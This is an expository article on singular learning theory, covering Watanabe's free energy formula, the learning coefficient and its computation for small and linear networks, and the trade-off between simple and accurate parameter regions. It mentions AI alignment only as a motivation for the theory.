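# Singular learning theory, free energy and AI alignment

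## Background: models, loss and Bayesian learning

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn from data, built for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it within Bayesian statistics, where learning means revising probabilities as data arrive. Its central quantity is the free energy, which measures how poorly a model, or one region of its parameters, accounts for the data. Watanabe's main result, the free energy formula, splits the free energy into one part for how well the model fits the data and another for the geometry of the solutions.

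AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, including in situations that training did not cover. One definition in use is AI that works without deviating from the designer's intention (Watanabe, 2024, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*). Singular learning theory interests alignment researchers because several solutions often fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs, and researchers might be able to use the free energy to predict which one a network will learn.

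Watanabe took degrees in physics and mathematical science, worked at the company Ricoh, and spent most of his career at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Textbook statistics in the 1990s assumed that every parameter setting gives a different distribution, which is not true of neural networks. He wrote in a grant report, listed in the Japanese research grant database KAKEN, that no learning theory at the time applied to neural networks. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999), he used tools from algebraic analysis and algebraic geometry to prove how their free energy grows with the number of examples. He published more papers, some with Shun-ichi Amari, and laid out the foundations in the book *Algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory* (2009).

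The book did not reach a wide audience at first. In a review also titled *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, Loménie suspected that it could be of the utmost importance for predicting how information systems behave, but thought its practical value was still unproven. Daniel Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, later brought the theory to deep learning and alignment. Years after the review, he said in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that as far as he knew only Watanabe and his collaborators had ever really studied how Bayesian learning proceeds in these models.

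### Models and their loss

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions specified by a list w of adjustable numbers, called parameters. We write p(y|x,w) for the probability of an output y given an input x and parameters w. In a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the next word or piece of a word. The parameters of a neural network are mostly its weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs before adding them up and applying a fixed non-linear function. A model of a coin toss has no input and only one parameter, the probability of heads.

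Statisticians score a parameter setting by the probability it gives to what actually happened. The loss on n examples is the average negative log-likelihood,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i|x_i,w),

with natural logarithms throughout. An output to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum; one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The likelihood itself, the product of all these probabilities, equals exp(−n L_n(w)). When the output is a number, a common choice is a normal distribution of fixed width centred on the network's output, and then the loss is the squared error, up to a constant and a scale factor. Least-squares fitting is thus a special case.

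The true loss L(w) is the average penalty over the distribution q that generates the data, and it measures how well the model performs in use. Since q is unknown, engineers estimate L(w) on test examples kept out of training. The training error is usually lower than this estimate, because training fits the parameters to the training examples, including their chance patterns. Suppose a fair coin lands heads seven times in ten. A bias of 0.7 fits those tosses best, with a loss of 0.611 per toss, but its average loss on further tosses is 0.780. The correct bias of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 on both.

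Even the correct model pays 0.693, since nobody can predict a fair coin. This unavoidable part is the entropy S of the data. The excess, here 0.780 − 0.693 = 0.087, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. For a coin it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)],

and for a model with inputs one averages the same sum over the inputs. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense: with the roles of the two coins exchanged, the value comes to 0.082. Because L(w) = S + KL, and S does not depend on w, minimising the true loss and minimising the divergence are the same task.

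### Prior, posterior and free energy

A Bayesian learner does not pick one w. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters fixed before any data come in, and multiplies it by the likelihood. Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior:

posterior(w) = φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw.

The normalising constant Z_n is the partition function. It is also the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the prior, so statisticians call it the marginal likelihood or the evidence. The free energy is its negative logarithm, F_n = −log Z_n.

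A coin's probability of heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each with prior probability one third, and we observe a particular sequence of ten tosses with seven heads.

| Bias | Loss per toss | Probability of the sequence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.950 | 0.000075 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.000977 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.002224 | 0.68 |

The average of the three sequence probabilities is Z_n = 0.00109, so the free energy is about 6.82. If we knew only the number of heads and not their order, we would multiply every probability by 120, which would lower the free energy by 4.79 without changing the posterior. The Bayesian learner predicts the next toss by averaging the three biases with their posterior weights, which gives a probability of 0.63 for heads.

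Free energies are mainly useful for comparing models. A model that allows only a fair coin has a free energy of 6.93 on the same tosses, so the three-bias model does slightly better, giving the tosses 1.12 times the probability. A model that allows only a bias of 0.7 would have a free energy of 6.11. The three-bias model's free energy is higher than that because it puts two thirds of its prior on values that fit less well.

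Information theorists read the same number as a code length. Here it is 6.82 natural units, or 9.84 bits, compared with the 10 bits needed to write down ten tosses one by one. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) shows that the free energy averaged over possible data sets equals nS plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the whole data set and the one the model gives it. A lower average free energy therefore means a closer match to the true distribution. The review also notes that the model and prior with the lowest free energy need not be the ones that predict new examples best.

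### Why the vocabulary comes from physics

In statistical physics, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), in suitable units. The posterior has the same form, with n L_n(w) as the energy and a temperature of 1. In Watanabe's 2024 review, the negative log-likelihood corresponds to the energy function, the posterior to the equilibrium state and the marginal likelihood to the partition function. One can also vary the temperature by multiplying the loss by an inverse temperature β. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian learning, and as β goes to infinity the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters.

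Physicists define the Helmholtz free energy as F = E − TS, where S here is the thermodynamic entropy, which grows with the number of microscopic states that look the same from outside. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes the resulting trade-off between low energy, which concentrates probability on a single state, and high entropy, which spreads it out. Bayesian free energy is likewise the sum of two terms, the posterior average of n L_n(w) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from posterior to prior. In the coin example these are 6.43 and 0.39. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) accordingly defines the entropy of learning as minus that divergence.

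The link between entropy and volume is easiest to see in one region of parameters at a time. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the same integral as before, taken over that region only, and the region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F_n), as *Programs as Singularities* (2025) states. If the loss has the same value ℓ throughout a region that holds a share V of the prior, the integral is V exp(−nℓ), and so

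F_n = nℓ − log V.

A region has lower free energy, and so more of the posterior, when its loss is lower or its volume is larger. Suppose a dial with ten equally likely settings controls the coin's bias, with eight settings giving 0.5, one giving 0.3 and one giving 0.7. After the same ten tosses, the fair-coin region has a free energy of 7.15 and the 0.7 region 8.41. The fair coin now holds 77 per cent of the posterior, although it fits the tosses less well, because more settings produce it. With thirty tosses and twenty-one heads, the bias of 0.7 holds about 60 per cent, because the loss term has grown with n while log V has stayed the same. In a neural network, the volume that matters also shrinks as n grows, and Watanabe's theory gives the rate.

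The analogy with physics is only between formulas, and the temperature in them does not have to be physical. The energy of a gas grows with the number of its particles, whereas n L_n(w) grows with the number of examples, for a network of fixed size. Physicists often let the number of components go to infinity, but Watanabe cautions that such a limit may not exist for networks with a complicated layered structure.

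### Other quantities called free energy

Computing Z_n means summing over every possible parameter setting, which is rarely feasible, so machine learning often uses a substitute called the variational free energy. This is the average of n L_n(w) under any manageable distribution r(w), plus the divergence from r to the prior. It exceeds F_n by the divergence from r to the true posterior, so it is an upper bound that equals F_n when r is the posterior. For the three-bias coin, an r that puts all its probability on 0.7 gives 7.21, and an r equal to the prior gives 7.51, while F_n is 6.82. The "evidence lower bound" that practitioners maximise is the negative of the variational free energy. Watanabe notes that in singular models the variational free energy grows with log n at a different rate from the Bayesian one, so the gap can matter for large n too.

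Many readers will know the term "free energy" from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which is a different theory. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, start from equations for a randomly fluctuating system. They argue that if a thing exists separately from its surroundings, its behaviour can be read as a form of Bayesian inference about those surroundings. Millidge (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle "influential and controversial" and presents it as the claim that a self-organising system can be construed as minimising variational free energy. The two theories share a formula and some ancestry in statistical physics, but Watanabe's theorems concern a given model, a prior and n examples. They assume nothing about brains or organisms,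 so doubts about Friston's principle do not affect them.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Engineers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants, not by computing a posterior. Training starts from random weights. Each step draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate controls the size of the move. The path is noisy because every batch is a random sample. After many thousands of steps, the engineers stop and keep the weights they have. SGD thus returns one parameter setting, whereas Bayesian learning returns a distribution over all of them. On the ten tosses, gradient descent free to choose any bias would settle at 0.7 and predict heads with probability 0.70, not the 0.63 of the Bayesian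 average. "Learning" also refers to two different processes here, since a posterior changes as the number of examples grows and SGD changes the weights as the number of steps grows. Murfet told Filan that carrying predictions over from one to the other was "not a theoretically justified step", and that researchers had to test it by experiment.

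## Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

In the dial example, each region had a fixed volume. In a neural network, the relevant volume is that of the parameters whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum, and this tolerance shrinks as the amount of data grows. The learning coefficient λ is the exponent that determines how fast the volume shrinks with the tolerance. It is low when a solution is highly degenerate, meaning that the parameters can move a long way near it with little or no change in the loss.

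### Regular and singular models

Watanabe divides models into regular and singular ones, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, follow him. A regular model meets two conditions. It is identifiable, which means that no two parameter settings give the same distribution, and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every w. The entries of that matrix are

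I_ij(w) = E[ ∂log p(y|x,w)/∂w_i · ∂log p(y|x,w)/∂w_j ],

where the average runs over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model itself. Positive definite means that a small step in any direction changes the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular.

The coin model is regular when its bias b is strictly between 0 and 1, because every bias gives a different distribution and the Fisher information, 1/[b(1−b)], is at least 4. A normal distribution with mean w³ and variance 1 is also identifiable, but its Fisher information, 9w⁴, is zero at w = 0, so the model is singular.

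For a network f(x,w) that predicts a number with normal noise of variance 1, the (i,j) entry of the Fisher matrix is the average of ∂f/∂w_i · ∂f/∂w_j over inputs, so a weight with no first-order effect on the output gives a row of zeros. When the model matches the true distribution exactly, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. The loss of a regular model therefore looks like a quadratic bowl around its minimum.

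### Where networks get their degeneracy

Take a network with one input, one output and H hidden units,

f(x) = a_1 σ(b_1 x) + … + a_H σ(b_H x),

where σ is the fixed non-linear function, b_i the incoming weight of unit i and a_i its outgoing weight. Suppose a_1 = 0. The first unit then adds nothing to the output, so b_1 can take any value. If σ is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is zero at zero, setting b_1 = 0 likewise leaves a_1 free. The settings that silence the unit form a cross, made of the lines a_1 = 0 and b_1 = 0. Near the centre of the cross tanh(b_1 x) is close to b_1 x, so if the best function has no use for the unit, the loss above the minimum is roughly a constant times a_1² b_1².

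Now suppose two units are identical, with b_1 = b_2 = b. Together they contribute (a_1 + a_2) σ(bx), so we can add any amount to a_1 and subtract it from a_2 without changing the function. The rows of the Fisher matrix for a_1 and a_2 are equal, so the matrix is not invertible.

When a tanh network has more units than the target function needs, every exact solution contains idle units or units that duplicate one another, up to a change of sign.

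In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the weights can also be rescaled without changing the function the network computes, and this is possible at every setting of the weights. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so dividing its incoming weights and bias by any positive α divides its output by α, and multiplying its outgoing weights by α restores the original function. A continuous curve of equivalent settings therefore runs through every point where the unit's weights are not all zero. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives the same identity for two whole layers.

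Swapping two hidden units, each with its incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function either. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the model is not identifiable. But if the units differ, the reordered settings are separate points in parameter space, and swapping creates no continuous path between them. Each point has identical surroundings, so counting them all multiplies the volume of good parameters by the same number at every tolerance and leaves the exponent unchanged. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetries and Singularities* that no finite symmetry creates flat directions, whereas a continuous symmetry can.

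### Volume scaling

Let K(w) be the excess loss, L(w) minus its minimum. When the model can represent the true distribution, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters with K(w) < ε. Watanabe proved that, if K is analytic (it equals its Taylor series near each point) and the parameter set is closed and bounded, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

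The learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. Weighting the volume by a prior that is positive at the solutions changes only the constant c. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify where the good parameters are.

Four small cases, each with parameters between −1 and 1, show how the exponent behaves.

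If K = x² + y², the region K < ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. This is the regular case with two parameters. When K is a positive definite quadratic form in d parameters, the region K < ε has volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2.

If K = (x+y)², the loss depends only on the sum of the parameters, as with the outgoing weights of two identical units. The good parameters form a strip along the line x + y = 0, with area 4√ε − ε, so λ = 1/2. K is constant in the direction along the strip, so that direction contributes nothing to λ.

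If K = x⁴ in one variable, the parameters with K < ε form the interval |x| < ε^(1/4), which has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. There is only one minimum, but the loss rises so slowly around it that λ is half its value for a quadratic.

The case K = x²y² is the idle tanh unit. Write δ = √ε, so that the condition becomes |xy| < δ. By symmetry, the area is four times the part with x and y between 0 and 1. There, when x < δ, every y qualifies, which gives an area of δ. When x lies between δ and 1, y has to be below δ/x, which gives

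∫ from δ to 1 of (δ/x) dx = δ log(1/δ).

The total is V(ε) = 4δ + 4δ log(1/δ) = 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). For small ε the second term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The extra logarithm comes from the centre of the cross, where the two lines of solutions meet.

| Excess loss K | λ | m | Share of parameters with K < 0.01 | Share with K < 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
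| (x+y)² | 1/2 | 1 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 2 | 33.0% | 5.6% |
| x⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 31.6% | 10.0% |

At a tolerance of 0.01, x²y² has a slightly larger volume of parameters within the tolerance than x⁴, although its λ is twice as high. At 0.0001, x⁴ has the larger volume. The learning coefficient describes how the volume scales in the limit of small tolerances, and at a moderate tolerance the constant and logarithmic factors can outweigh it.

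### The zeta function and resolution of singularities

Mathematicians often define λ through an integral, the zeta function of the model:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when the real part of z is positive, and the function extends analytically to the rest of the complex plane, except at certain poles, where it becomes infinite. The poles are all real, negative and rational. The largest is −λ, and its order is m.

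The two definitions agree because ζ(z) is the integral of ε^z over all tolerances ε, weighted by the volume gained at each one. If V(ε) = ε^λ for ε between 0 and 1, the volume gained between ε and ε + dε is λ ε^(λ−1) dε, and the integral of λ ε^(z+λ−1) is λ/(z+λ), which has a pole at −λ. A factor of log(1/ε) in the volume raises the order of the pole by one. For x⁴ with a uniform prior, ζ(z) = 1/(4z+1), with a pole at −1/4. For x²y² it is 1/(2z+1)², with a double pole at −1/2. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a third definition, in which λ is the largest value such that the integral of K^(−c) around the solution is finite for every c below it.

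These integrals are easy because the loss is a product of powers. For a general loss, the set of solutions can cross itself or have sharp points, and no such shortcut is available. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities, from 1964, guarantees that one can always change coordinates, patch by patch, until the loss has this simple form. In the new coordinates u,

K = u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element is b(u) |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| du,

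where b(u) is positive. The powers h_j record how much the change of coordinates squeezes volume. The integral then splits into one-variable integrals, and

λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

taken over all coordinates and patches. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that reach this minimum.

For the disc, substituting x = u and y = uv turns the loss x² + y² into u²(1 + v²) and the volume element into |u| du dv. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it does not affect λ. That leaves k = 1 and h = 1 for the coordinate u, which gives λ = (1+1)/2 = 1, as before. A second patch, with the roles of x and y exchanged, gives the same value. For a large model, however, finding the right substitutions is extremely hard.

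### The local learning coefficient

A trained network sits at one solution, and solutions can differ in how degenerate they are. Lau and colleagues therefore introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*). It is the volume exponent within a small ball around a local minimum w*, with the excess loss measured from L(w*). The ball has to be small enough that no point in it has a lower loss than w*, but w* need not be a global minimum.

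For K = x²y⁴, the solutions again lie on the two axes. Near the point (0.5, 0) the loss behaves like y⁴, so the LLC is 1/4. Near (0, 0.5) it behaves like x², so the LLC is 1/2. At the origin the LLC is 1/4. The global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima, which is 1/4 here, because the most degenerate solutions dominate the volume when ε is small.

The LLC depends on the true distribution and on how the model represents functions. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model,

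f(x,w) = w⁸ f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f_2(x), with w between 0 and 1,

where f_1 is the identity function and f_2 a random lookup table. If f_1 is the truth, the solution is w = 1 and its coefficient is 1/2. If f_2 is the truth, the solution is w = 0, the excess loss grows like w¹⁶, and the coefficient is 1/16. The lookup table takes far longer to describe, yet it has the lower coefficient. The authors call the example contrived, since the weights of a real network do more than blend two ready-made functions. It does rule out reading a low LLC as simplicity in every sense of the word.

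For a smooth loss, λ is at most d/2 when the minimum w* lies inside the parameter region and the prior is positive there. The gradient is zero at such a minimum, so by Taylor's theorem K(w) ≤ C|w − w*|² near w* for some constant C. Every point within √(ε/C) of w* then has an excess loss of at most ε. These points fill a ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so V(ε) cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2). Without these conditions, the bound can fail. For example, if K = x and the parameter runs from 0 to 1, the minimum lies on the edge and λ = 1, while d/2 = 1/2. Since a regular model has λ = d/2, one can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

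**Change of coordinates.** λ and m stay the same when we reparameterize the model by a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Near the solution, such a map scales volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so the new V(ε) lies between two constant multiples of the old one. The volume at a fixed ε can change. If the inverse isn't smooth, λ can change too. For example, substituting w = u³ turns w² into u⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6. Resolution of singularities uses substitutions whose inverses aren't smooth, so it must keep track of the powers h_j.

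### How it differs from flatness

Researchers had long suspected that "flat" minima, where the loss rises slowly, correspond to simpler networks. They usually measure flatness by the largest eigenvalue, trace or determinant of the Hessian. In a regular model, these numbers affect only the constant c in the volume formula, so a narrow bowl and a wide one have the same λ.

Hessian measures also depend on arbitrary choices of scale, as Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017. For example, a single ReLU unit with positive weights a and b matches the true function when ab = 1, and with suitably scaled inputs, K = (ab − 1)²/2. At each solution, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1. The two settings compute the same function and have the same LLC, 1/2, but the second looks about fifty times sharper by the Hessian.

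One could instead count the non-zero eigenvalues. This gives the rank ρ of the Hessian, which does not depend on the scale. But it treats a direction in which the loss grows like x⁴ as if it were completely flat. The rank still limits λ. In suitable coordinates the loss is a sum of ρ squares plus a function of the other d − ρ coordinates. The squares contribute ρ/2. The remaining function is never negative and has no quadratic terms, so its lowest terms have degree at least 4, and it contributes at most (d − ρ)/4. Therefore

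ρ/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + ρ)/4.

The rank is 1 for both x² + y⁴ and (x+y)², but λ is 3/4 for the first, the upper limit, and 1/2 for the second, the lower limit. When a large share of a network's eigenvalues are zero, the gap between the limits can be wide.

### Where exact values are available

**Reduced-rank regression.** This model predicts several outputs from several inputs through a product of two matrices, and is the same as a linear network with one hidden layer. Aoyagi and Watanabe determined its coefficients in 2005. If there are as many inputs as outputs, say a of each, the hidden layer has s ≤ a units and the true map is zero, then

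λ = (as − ⌊s²/4⌋)/2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The multiplicity is 2 if s is odd and 1 if it is even. With a = s = 1 this is the x²y² case again. With ten inputs, ten outputs and three hidden units, the model has 60 parameters and λ = 14, less than half of d/2 = 30.

**Deep linear networks.** These multiply the input by several matrices in a row, with no non-linear function in between. They can compute only linear maps, but their solutions have a complicated geometry. Aoyagi found the coefficient for any number of layers in 2024. Let r be the rank of the true map, and let Δ_j be the width of layer j minus r, counting the input and output as layers. Select the ℓ + 1 narrowest layers, and let s be the sum of their Δ_j. The right ℓ is the one for which s ≥ ℓΔ_j for every layer selected and s < ℓΔ_j for every layer left out. With a = s − ℓ(⌈s/ℓ⌉ − 1), where these brackets mean rounding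 up,

λ = [r(H_in + H_out) − r²]/2 + a(ℓ−a)/(4ℓ) + s²/(4ℓ) − (ΣΔ_j²)/4,

and m = a(ℓ−a) + 1. Here H_in and H_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the last sum runs over the selected layers. The first term is half the dimension of the set of linear maps of rank r, and the others come from the capacity that the true map does not use.

Suppose every layer has ten units and the true map has rank 2.

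| Weight matrices | Parameters | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 42 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 38 |
| 8 | 800 | 400 | 36 |

The single matrix is a regular model. Adding matrices adds parameters but lowers λ, because the same map can be factorised in more ways. Lau and colleagues saw the same trend when they applied the formula to randomly drawn networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers. The theorem gives the global coefficient, so an individual solution may have a higher LLC. It also assumes that the true function is linear and has a rank that the network can represent. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) states these assumptions explicitly. Aoyagi later added bias terms, which raise λ by half the number of outputs, however many hidden layers there are.

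**One non-linear hidden layer.** Aoyagi's 2025 paper also treats ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For smooth activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) shows that 2λ is at most the rank of the Fisher matrix plus a number of terms from the activation function's Taylor series. One counts terms from the lowest order up, as long as their orders sum to no more than the number of incoming weights of the redundant units, those that the true function does not need. The count also cannot exceed the number of outgoing weights of those units.

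A network with one input, nine tanh units and one output has 18 weights if it has no biases. The Taylor series of tanh has terms of order 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first three orders sum to 9, the number of units, so the rule counts three terms. If the true function is zero, the Fisher rank is zero at the point where all the weights are zero, and λ there is at most 3/2, compared with 9 for a regular model with 18 parameters. With one input, the rule gives the known exact values, but with two or more inputs the true coefficient can be lower than the bound.

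**Models with two parameters.** *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes λ exactly when the divergence can be replaced by a two-variable polynomial with the same λ. The algorithm plots each term x^α y^β as a point (α, β), adds everything above and to the right of each point, and takes the convex hull. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the candidate value is 1/δ. This gives the correct value of 1/2 for x²y², but it gives 1 for (x+y)², which is too high. Substituting y − x for y turns (x+y)² into y², and the diagonal then gives the correct value of 1/2. The algorithm checks whether such a substitution is needed and, if so, makes it. An older method based on the same idea could run forever on some polynomials, but the paper proves a limit on the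 number of steps the new algorithm takes.

It has been applied to small networks that use the same two-by-two weight matrix in every layer and raise each hidden unit's value to the power r. All the learning coefficients computed at the origin fit the formula λ = 3(r−1)/[4(r^L − 1)], where L is the number of layers. When r = 2, λ falls from 3/4 for one layer to 3/124 for five.

**Symmetry in attention.** Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to select which parts of the input to combine. An attention head scores pairs of positions with two d-by-k matrices, A for queries and B for keys, which affect the scores only through their product ABᵀ. Multiplying A by any invertible k-by-k matrix and B by the inverse of its transpose leaves every score unchanged, which gives a continuous symmetry with k² dimensions. Varadarajan and colleagues calculated the effect of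 this symmetry in a graph-attention model trained to reproduce a "teacher" of the same form. If the teacher's product has the full rank k, then λ = (2dk − k²)/2, so each dimension of the symmetry lowers λ by one half from its regular value.

If the teacher has a lower rank r, subtracting k² no longer gives the right answer. For example, when d = 10, k = 4 and r = 2, 36 of the 80 parameter directions have ordinary quadratic curvature and 12 are completely flat. In the other 32, the Hessian is zero but the loss still rises at higher order. The exact learning coefficient is 25.5, which is between half the Hessian rank (18) and half the number of directions that are not flat (34).

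The result holds for solutions in which the unused columns of both matrices are zero, and for any solution that the symmetry can turn these into. It also assumes that every change in the product is detectable from the data. The paper has no experiments and does not cover a full transformer.

Exact values are scarce outside these families. Lau and colleagues also estimated the LLC of ResNet18, an image classifier, but had no true coefficient to compare their estimates with. For such networks, researchers estimate the LLC numerically by sampling parameters around the solution.

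## The free energy formula and the choice between solutions

Watanabe's main theorem gives the free energy of a singular model when the number of examples n is large. Let w_0 be a parameter that minimises the true loss. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the theorem as

F_n = n L_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R_n.

The term nL_n(w_0) measures fit. It is the length in nats of the shortest code for the data that uses w_0, and it grows in proportion to n. The term λ log n is the extra code length that comes from having to find good parameters within the prior, and it grows much more slowly. The term containing the multiplicity m is very small, since log log n is only 2.6 at a million examples. R_n is a random remainder that varies between data sets, but its distribution converges as n grows. If the prior is positive at the solutions, its exact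 shape affects only R_n.

### Where the terms come from

The partition function Z_n is an integral over all parameters. Taking out the factor exp(−nL_n(w_0)) leaves

Z_n = exp(−n L_n(w_0)) ∫ exp(−n K_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w_0) is the excess loss on the data. This accounts for the term nL_n(w_0). For the rest, replace K_n for the moment by its average K, the true excess loss.

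All parameters with the same K contribute equally, so we can sort them by excess loss instead of by position. If V(t) is the share of the prior with K below t, the integral becomes

∫ exp(−nt) V′(t) dt.

The volume law says that V(t) ≈ c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1) for small t, so to leading order V′(t) is cλ t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1). Substituting t = s/n gives

cλ n^(−λ) ∫ s^(λ−1) e^(−s) (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds.

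The factor e^(−s) suppresses large values of s, so log s is negligible beside log n. What remains is c Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), where Γ is the gamma function. Its negative logarithm is

λ log n − (m−1) log log n − log[c Γ(λ+1)].

Most of the integral comes from values of s around λ, where the excess loss is about λ/n. The relevant tolerance with n examples is therefore of order 1/n, and the free energy is roughly nL_n(w_0) − log V(1/n). This has the same form as the free energy of the dial in the coin example, nℓ − log V, except that the volume now shrinks as n grows, so each doubling of n adds λ bits to the −log V term.

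For the four small losses of the previous section, with a uniform prior, the integral of exp(−nK) can be worked out directly.

| Excess loss K | Minus log of the integral, n = 100 | The same, n = 10,000 | λ log n − (m−1) log log n, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 4.85 | 9.45 | 9.21 |
| (x+y)² | 2.45 | 4.73 | 4.61 |
| x²y² | 1.23 | 3.01 | 2.38 |
| x⁴ | 1.25 | 2.40 | 2.30 |

x²y² and x⁴ swap order between the two sample sizes, as their volumes did between the two tolerances. Using only the terms that grow with sample size is least accurate for x²y², because the logarithmic factor of x²y² converges slowly.

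We still have to put the noise back. On a finite data set the excess loss differs from its average, and Watanabe writes the difference as

K_n(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n is a random function with mean zero. With s = nK, the exponent −nK_n becomes −s + √s ξ_n. When s is of order one, the noise is of order one too. It therefore multiplies the integral by a random factor that does not grow with n, and the logarithm of this factor goes into R_n.

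At the solutions, where K = 0, ξ_n has the form 0/0. Resolution of singularities fixes this by giving new coordinates in which the log-likelihood ratio between w_0 and w is divisible by the square root of K. The zeros then cancel, so ξ_n is well defined everywhere and converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

### The regular case

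For a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula becomes

F_n ≈ n L_n(w_0) + (d/2) log n.

This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and statisticians still use to choose between models. Schwarz's version uses the best-fitting parameter instead of the unknown w_0, which changes the total only by an amount that stays bounded.

For a singular model, the BIC can rank candidates in the wrong order. In the earlier example of linear networks with ten units per layer, a single matrix has 100 parameters and λ = 50, and a product of eight matrices has 800 parameters and λ = 36. Both can represent the truth, so their best fits are equally good. At n = 10,000, the BIC penalty is 461 nats for the single matrix and 3,684 for the product, so it strongly favours the single matrix. The free energy penalty is 461 nats for the single matrix and 332 for the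 product, which favours the product by 129 nats, apart from the constant terms.

A later criterion, the singular BIC, replaces d/2 with an estimate of λ but still leaves out the constant terms. Watanabe's *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) compares several such approximations and notes that they match the free energy only up to the log n term.

### Regions and phase transitions

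The formula also applies to separate regions of one model's parameter space. Split the space into finitely many regions, each with its own best parameter w_i in its interior and its own learning coefficient λ_i. The integral Z_n is the sum of the integrals over the regions, and for each region

F_n(i) ≈ n L_n(w_i) + λ_i log n + c_i,

where c_i collects everything that grows more slowly than log n. With N regions, the free energy of the whole model lies between the smallest F_n(i) and that value minus log N, as Watanabe shows. The best region therefore nearly determines the total.

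The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F_n(i)), so the odds between two regions are

P(region 1)/P(region 2) = exp(F_n(2) − F_n(1)).

Suppose region 1 is simple and region 2 accurate. The loss at the best point of region 2 is lower by ΔL, and its learning coefficient is higher by Δλ. On average over data sets, and without the constants, region 1 leads by

Δλ log n − n ΔL.

The logarithm is larger at first, but the linear term eventually overtakes it. The two regions tie when n/log n = Δλ/ΔL. (The equation has another root just above n = 1, where the formula does not apply.)

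Take a loss gap of 0.01 and a gap of 20 in λ.

| n | Loss term, nΔL | Complexity term, Δλ log n | Region ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | simple, by 84 nats |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | tie |
| 50,000 | 500 | 216 | accurate, by 284 nats |

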